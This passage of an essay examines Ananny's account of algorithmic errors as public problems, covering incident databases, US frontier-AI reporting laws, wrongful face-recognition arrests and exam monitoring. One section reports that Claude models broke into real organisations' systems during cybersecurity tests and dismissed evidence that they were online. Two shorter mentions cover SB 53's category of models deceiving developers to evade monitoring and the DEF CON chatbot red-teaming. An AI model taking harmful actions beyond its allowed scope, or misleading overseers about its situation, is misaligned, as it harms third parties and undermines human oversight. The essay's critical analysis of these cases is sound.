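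Li and colleagues' findings don't show that developers are responsible for only a minority of incidents, because they looked for the technical or human problem that "most proximally" (most directly) contributed to the harm. This gives them a rule for where to stop tracing causes, which Ananny lacks, but it also makes them more likely to name the user, who is usually the last person to act before the harm. For instance, when they could identify the tool behind a fake nude image, it was built on an openly available model, but the person who made the image is the nearer cause. They did sometimes record two failures together. When a lawyer filed invented cases that a chatbot had supplied, they counted both the chatbot's false statements and the lawyer's failure to check them.

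Their figures partly support Ananny's argument about biased data. Only 25 incidents involved poor-quality training data, the category that includes data reflecting social biases. More than three times as many involved problems with how developers had collected or used data, for example without people's informed consent. Those people could reasonably object to being in the dataset at all, and adding more data does not address that objection.

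The databases also miss certain errors. Li and colleagues warn that deepfakes are probably over-reported because they are sensational, while problems inside companies are under-reported because developers have little reason to publicise them. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which uses a language model to classify incidents, places only 2% of them before a system's deployment. Both databases Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event, so they tend to miss harms that build up slowly. A face detector that is consistently somewhat less accurate on darker skin may not appear in them until someone complains or a journalist writes about it.

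### What the law counts

A database cannot require anyone to answer questions. Cooper and colleagues adopt the political scientist Mark Bovens's idea that accountability needs a forum, a body to which someone must explain their conduct and which may be able to punish them. Reporting laws can create such a forum, but only for events they define as reportable. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) envisages reports from companies, users, victims and anyone else who knows of an incident, and defines incidents by their effects.

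California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is much narrower. As Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains, it applies to developers of the most advanced models, who must report "critical safety incidents". The law lists four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
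- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

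Under California's SB 53, developers have 15 days to report. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties for breaches, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025).

New York modelled the final version of its RAISE Act closely on California's law, and the act also requires reports of critical safety incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reports and a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. New York's regulators will therefore hear about incidents sooner than California's, but the two laws cover much the same kinds of companies and events.

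None of the errors in Ananny's essay would qualify under either law. A face detector, an airline's booking software and an image cropper are not frontier models, so the laws would not cover them even if they did serious damage. The laws also exclude most everyday errors by the most advanced models, including invented court cases, biased answers and most deepfakes. This limit is deliberate, and a committee analysis from the California State Assembly calls SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" aimed at the most powerful and expensive models. Other bodies can examine some of the excluded errors, as air accident investigators did with the load sheets and a human rights institute did with Pocornie's exams. But those bodies cover only particular sectors and wrongs, so there may be no body to examine an error that falls outside them.

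### A diagnosis that changed in two months

A recent case at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, shows how much depends on who diagnoses an error. (Neither Ananny nor Anthropic draws this comparison with his framings.) Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a fault in how the models themselves behave. The main remedies were to secure the test environments and monitor them better.

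In September, Anthropic revised that judgment in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth incident. Anthropic still named the misconfiguration and believed that properly isolating the tests would have prevented the incidents. But it now also blamed the models' conduct. They had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and been willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. This called for further remedies, including testing for such behaviour before release and more training against it. Anthropic also conceded that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed.

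The two causes are compatible and need separate repairs, so it was worth looking for the second. Sealing the test environment wouldn't change how a model behaves when some other barrier fails, and the open connection would still need closing even if the model behaved better. Neither diagnosis fits Ananny's three framings well, which is further evidence that his typology is incomplete.

The case also supports his claim about power. Anthropic found the incidents, described them, changed its mind about the cause and chose the repairs. The two affected organisations it had reached by July had not noticed the break-ins. SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to report the incidents, since Anthropic described no deaths or injuries, no catastrophic damage and no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates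 AI models, investigate the incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff.

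## When does an error become a public problem?

Ananny hopes that people will turn some algorithmic errors into public problems, so that companies can't simply debug them in private and on their own schedule. The idea of a public problem has a long history in philosophy and sociology, which he covers mostly in footnotes.

Ananny's answer begins with the American philosopher John Dewey. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), Dewey pointed out that a bargain between two people can affect others who had no part in it. He called those others a public if the effects were serious enough that people "deemed" it necessary to have those effects managed systematically, usually through laws and officials. A licence for exam software fits this description, since the vendor and the university sign it but the software flags students.

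In *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981), a book about drinking and driving, the sociologist Joseph Gusfield asked who gets to describe a public problem. American institutions mostly blamed road deaths on drunk drivers, though they could also have blamed the design of cars or the lack of any other way home from a bar. Gusfield wrote that a group "owns" a public problem if it has the authority to define it for everyone else. Owners can influence who takes the blame and who has to find a solution. Ananny's later argument about the power to declare a failure is very similar.

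Noortje Marres, also a sociologist, added objects to the account. McKelvey, Redden and colleagues (2024), in *(Un)stable diffusions*, quote her description of material things as "props for the performance of public involvement". Twitter's cropping software was such a prop because testing it gave strangers something to do together and argue about, whereas the airline passengers with the title "Miss" had nothing comparable.

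### Three conditions

On the last page of his essay, Ananny says that errors become public problems if people see them as things that nobody can opt out of, that require collective action, and that create new shared consequences.

The first condition, that people can't opt out, fits exam monitoring because a student usually can't refuse the software and still take the test. But it is unclear whether people must be unable to avoid the product or its consequences. The condition works better, and is closer to Dewey's definition of a public, if it refers to consequences. Someone who has never opened an image generator can still appear in a deepfake, and most of the incidents that Li and colleagues studied harmed people other than the user.

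Ananny and Hudson mention a case that illustrates the third condition. During the Los Angeles fires in January 2025, a technical fault sent false evacuation alerts to people's phones. Officials feared that residents would get used to false alarms and ignore real ones. Each alert was a small nuisance, but together they could have weakened a warning system the whole city relied on.

The second condition is the weakest because it comes close to assuming what it should establish. Someone who trusts the vendor to fix its own software will deny that the error requires collective action, and the condition gives them no reason to think otherwise. Ananny doesn't put it this way, but the condition would be more useful as a factual claim that no single party has both the means and the motive to fix the error, because people could check that. The airline had both, since it didn't want its aircraft taking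 off on wrong weights. A student whom the software can't detect has the motive but not the means.

Conditions that people can check are hard to reconcile with Ananny's claim that public problems are "never found; they are always made". His wording could avoid the conflict, since he only requires people to *see* errors as meeting the conditions. But then a false rumour about voting machines would qualify if enough people believed it. Ananny evidently doesn't want that, since earlier in the essay he refers to "unjust conditions that people cannot avoid", without mentioning how anyone sees them, and he later wrote that a public problem is not merely a moral panic.

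Dewey and Gusfield suggest a better answer. Consequences can be real before anyone recognises them, but recognising them takes work. The proctoring software at Louisville was flagging darker-skinned students more often before any researcher counted the flags. Someone then had to count them, persuade others that the difference mattered, and find a body that would act on it. Any of these steps could fail, and the software would still be flagging those students more often. On this reading, the consequences already exist, and people turn them into a public problem. Gusfield might have objected to separating the two so neatly, since much of his book is about how uncertain findings on drinking and driving came to look like settled facts.

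### Robert Williams and the Detroit police

Ananny only briefly describes the case that best fits his conditions. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and young daughters and held him for 30 hours, "all because" a racially discriminatory face-recognition system had mistaken him for a local robber.

The ACLU's longer account, *Williams v. City of Detroit*, involves many more people, though it gives Williams's side because the ACLU represented him. After someone shoplifted several watches from a Detroit shop in 2018, police sent a blurry still from the security video to the Michigan State Police for a face-recognition search. The search returned Williams's expired driving licence photo as a possible match. Detroit police then put his photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who had not been in the shop and knew the thief only from the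 same poor footage. Finally, a detective applied for an arrest warrant without telling the magistrate how weak this evidence was. By writing "all because", Ananny attributes the whole error to the software, which is the kind of narrow view he criticises in others.

Williams had no way to opt out of the search. His arrest harmed one family, but the same thing could happen to anyone whose photo the police can search. Mistaken identification is much older than computers, but software can now pick a stranger out of a huge collection because he looks like the suspect. Police can then ask a witness whether he looks like the suspect, producing what the ACLU calls a "rigged lineup".

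Detroit's police had the means to fix this themselves, but their reforms were apparently not enough. The department said in a statement quoted in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) that it wrote a face-recognition policy after the incident, with three independent sign-offs. It announced new rules in August 2023, after a woman who was eight months pregnant said she had been wrongly charged with carjacking, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*.

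Williams sued in April 2021, and the city settled on 28 June 2024. It paid him $300,000 and accepted rules set out in the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024). Police may not hold a line-up based on a face-recognition lead alone, and a lead plus a line-up is never enough for a warrant. Detectives must document independent evidence and get two supervisors to approve the warrant application. Witnesses see one photo at a time, and nobody may tell them that the software picked anyone out.

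The rules also require a record of how many other photos of the same person were in the database but did not come up in the search. If the database holds five photos of a man and the search returns only one, the absence of the other four is a reason to doubt the match. The police must also review every case since 2017 in which they used face recognition to get an arrest warrant, and tell the prosecutor if they had no other evidence or only a line-up. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

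The settlement binds only Detroit, and the same kind of arrest has happened elsewhere. In July 2025, US Marshals arrested a 50-year-old woman named Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. She is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. Her complaint alleges that police treated an uncorroborated face-recognition result as sufficient grounds for arrest (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

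Other cases reached the courts in 2026. A man named Dillon sued police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, over a 2023 arrest for a crime committed more than 300 miles from where he says he was. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen such arrests in recent years. That figure includes only known cases, and a defendant who never learns that police used facial recognition can't report it. *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) reports that the Reno, Nevada, police department's liability for another arrest depends on how it trained its officers.

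The most important ruling so far came from Kentucky in November 2026. Alain Vizcay Osorio had been jailed over a fraudulent cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss his suit against the detective, writing that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". For now, the judge also denied the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they violate clearly established law. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided what he did.

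This is the sort of "good" case that Ananny's legal comparison calls for, because a judge has drawn a general principle from one man's arrest, even if other courts don't have to follow it. It also shows the limits of written rules, because according to Osorio's complaint, his local police department already had a policy of treating face recognition only as a source of leads.

None of these remedies would stop police from using the software. Ananny asks why they still use it at all, when both face recognition and the prison system treat Black men worse than others. The ACLU also calls any police use "deeply problematic", but it accepted rules on how Detroit may use the software.

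### Exam monitoring in European law

European legislators have already decided that exam monitoring needs public rules. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, lists systems for detecting prohibited behaviour by students during tests as "high-risk". The listing depends on a system's purpose and requires no evidence that a student was harmed. That would have mattered at USC, where the task force knew of unequal treatment but had not identified a student who was harmed.

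Providers of high-risk systems must tell customers how accurate their products are, including for particular groups of people where appropriate. USC's vendor had not volunteered this information. Providers must also design each system so that the people overseeing it can watch for their own tendency to trust its output too readily, as Duolingo's reviewers did. The Act set these duties to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

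Exam monitoring easily meets Ananny's first condition. On the factual reading, it also meets his second, because a university can't repair a vendor's model or check an update the vendor doesn't disclose. The third is more doubtful, because thousands of students may each have a bad exam without anything happening to them as a group. They mainly share the software and the possibility of needing a degree from a university that uses it. The Act also allows monitoring if the provider and the university follow the rules, so it doesn't address Ananny's larger question of why universities need the software.

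### How algorithms fall

An error can meet all three conditions without anybody acting on it. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when people do act. They built timelines of 40 cases from around the world in which critics wanted an organisation to give up an algorithm. The organisations had abandoned 24 of the algorithms in at least one place.

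The campaigns tended to go through similar stages, though not always in the same order. People discover that an algorithm exists or does harm, gather evidence about it, and spread the news. Its owners respond and eventually decide whether to repair it, abandon it or leave it alone. In the last stage, the algorithm is gone, but people may still be living with its decisions.

Owners chose to drop most of the abandoned algorithms, often under pressure. Oregon spent four years piloting software to screen reports of child abuse. It decided to stop two weeks after an Associated Press story, which also prompted questions from a US senator. Courts could force unwilling owners to stop, but that took years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's care benefits, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to get a settlement.

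Complaints settled in private were much less likely to end an algorithm's use or resolve the criticism. When Zoom's virtual backgrounds worked badly for people with darker skin, the company invited the author of a viral tweet to a call. He came away satisfied that Zoom was serious, but nobody else knew what it had promised.

This supports Ananny's view that turning an error into a public problem takes work, and it identifies some of that work. But the researchers chose cases with plenty of public documentation, so the sample leaves out campaigns that nobody noticed, and 24 out of 40 cannot be read as a success rate. They also cannot separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the harm itself, since worse harms probably attract more publicity.

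They also found that most owners did not revisit their algorithms' past decisions. Employers, for instance, did not reconsider rejected applications. Detroit's review of old cases is unusual, and it came from a settlement that left the algorithm in use.

### Generative AI and the experts

Ananny later applied the idea to generative AI in *Making Generative Artificial Intelligence a Public Problem* (2024), which works through three scenes of AI failure. McKelvey and colleagues quote the article's main claim, that generative AI is both "an object of public concern" and "an agent in public life". This complicates Dewey's account, in which people become a public by investigating and discussing what affects them. If they use chatbots to do this, the system whose errors they want to discuss also supplies some of the discussion.

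Ananny made a similar argument for a wider audience in *To Reckon with Generative AI, Make It a Public Problem*, a short essay published in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology* in early 2024. He compares generative AI to a language that people use to understand the world. He argues that when it invents facts or garbles a summary, the harm extends beyond the reader, because people start to distrust media in general. That distrust would be a shared consequence in Dewey's sense, and even people who never use a chatbot couldn't avoid it. But the essay gives no evidence of how large the effect is.

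The 2022 essay was about which errors are public problems, whereas these later pieces are about whether a whole technology is one. That makes it harder to say who should repair what. Ananny and Hudson returned to errors in their 2025 introduction to a forum of short articles. They contrast one-off oddities with public problems, which they define as "ongoing, shared circumstances" that need auditing, governance and "binding judgments of cause and accountability". The word "ongoing" is a useful addition because it rules out a single wrongful arrest but not a police practice that keeps producing them. A binding judgment also needs a court or regulator to make it, which the 2022 essay's three conditions did not mention.

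In April 2026, Ananny gave a talk on the subject in Seattle. According to the University of Washington's announcement, *Making Generative AI into a Public Problem* (2026), the talk was about how people often treat generative AI as an abstraction and overlook the particular systems and their effects. The university's summary suggests that he too sees a danger in treating the technology as one large problem.

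In the 2024 magazine essay, Ananny also tells readers not to accept two claims that technology companies and AI "godfathers" (a nickname for pioneers of the field such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio) make about generative AI: that it is an existential threat and that only technologists can manage it. He objects mainly to the second claim. He thinks public problems should not be left to private companies or self-appointed caretakers who work with proprietary knowledge.

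The two halves don't have to go together. Bengio signed a 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, which is a request for public control. A threat to everyone's survival would also meet Ananny's conditions better than any of his own examples, since nobody could opt out of it. Ananny has a stronger point about ownership in Gusfield's sense. McKelvey and colleagues write that the letter framed months of news coverage, so a small group had a great deal of influence over what the public thought the problem was.

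There is a serious case for leaving much of the work to experts. The journalist Walter Lippmann, Dewey's opponent in the 1920s, argued that citizens have neither the time nor the knowledge to form a sound opinion on every public question. One of Ananny's own examples supports Lippmann. Researchers reviewed more than 600 models and tools for diagnosing Covid-19 or predicting how ill patients would become, and found that none was clinically useful. Developers had trained and tested them badly, in ways a patient could hardly have noticed. Passengers likewise contributed nothing to the investigation of the airline's load sheets, and didn't need to.

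Dewey accepted that experts should establish the facts, but he denied that they should decide alone what to do about them, because only the people affected can say what they need. An expert in face detection can measure how often a detector misses darker-skinned students, but has no special authority on whether students should have to put up with being watched at home.

Some organisers have tried to combine the two by letting members of the public test AI systems. At DEF CON, a computer security conference, thousands of people tried to make leading developers' chatbots misbehave in August 2023. Developers can use the results to improve their models, and participants who disagree about whether an answer is harmful have to discuss what the system should do. So before anyone gets hurt, such an event can create a small public of the kind Dewey described. But the developers supply the models and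 decide afterwards what to fix, so participants can't require a repair when they declare a failure.
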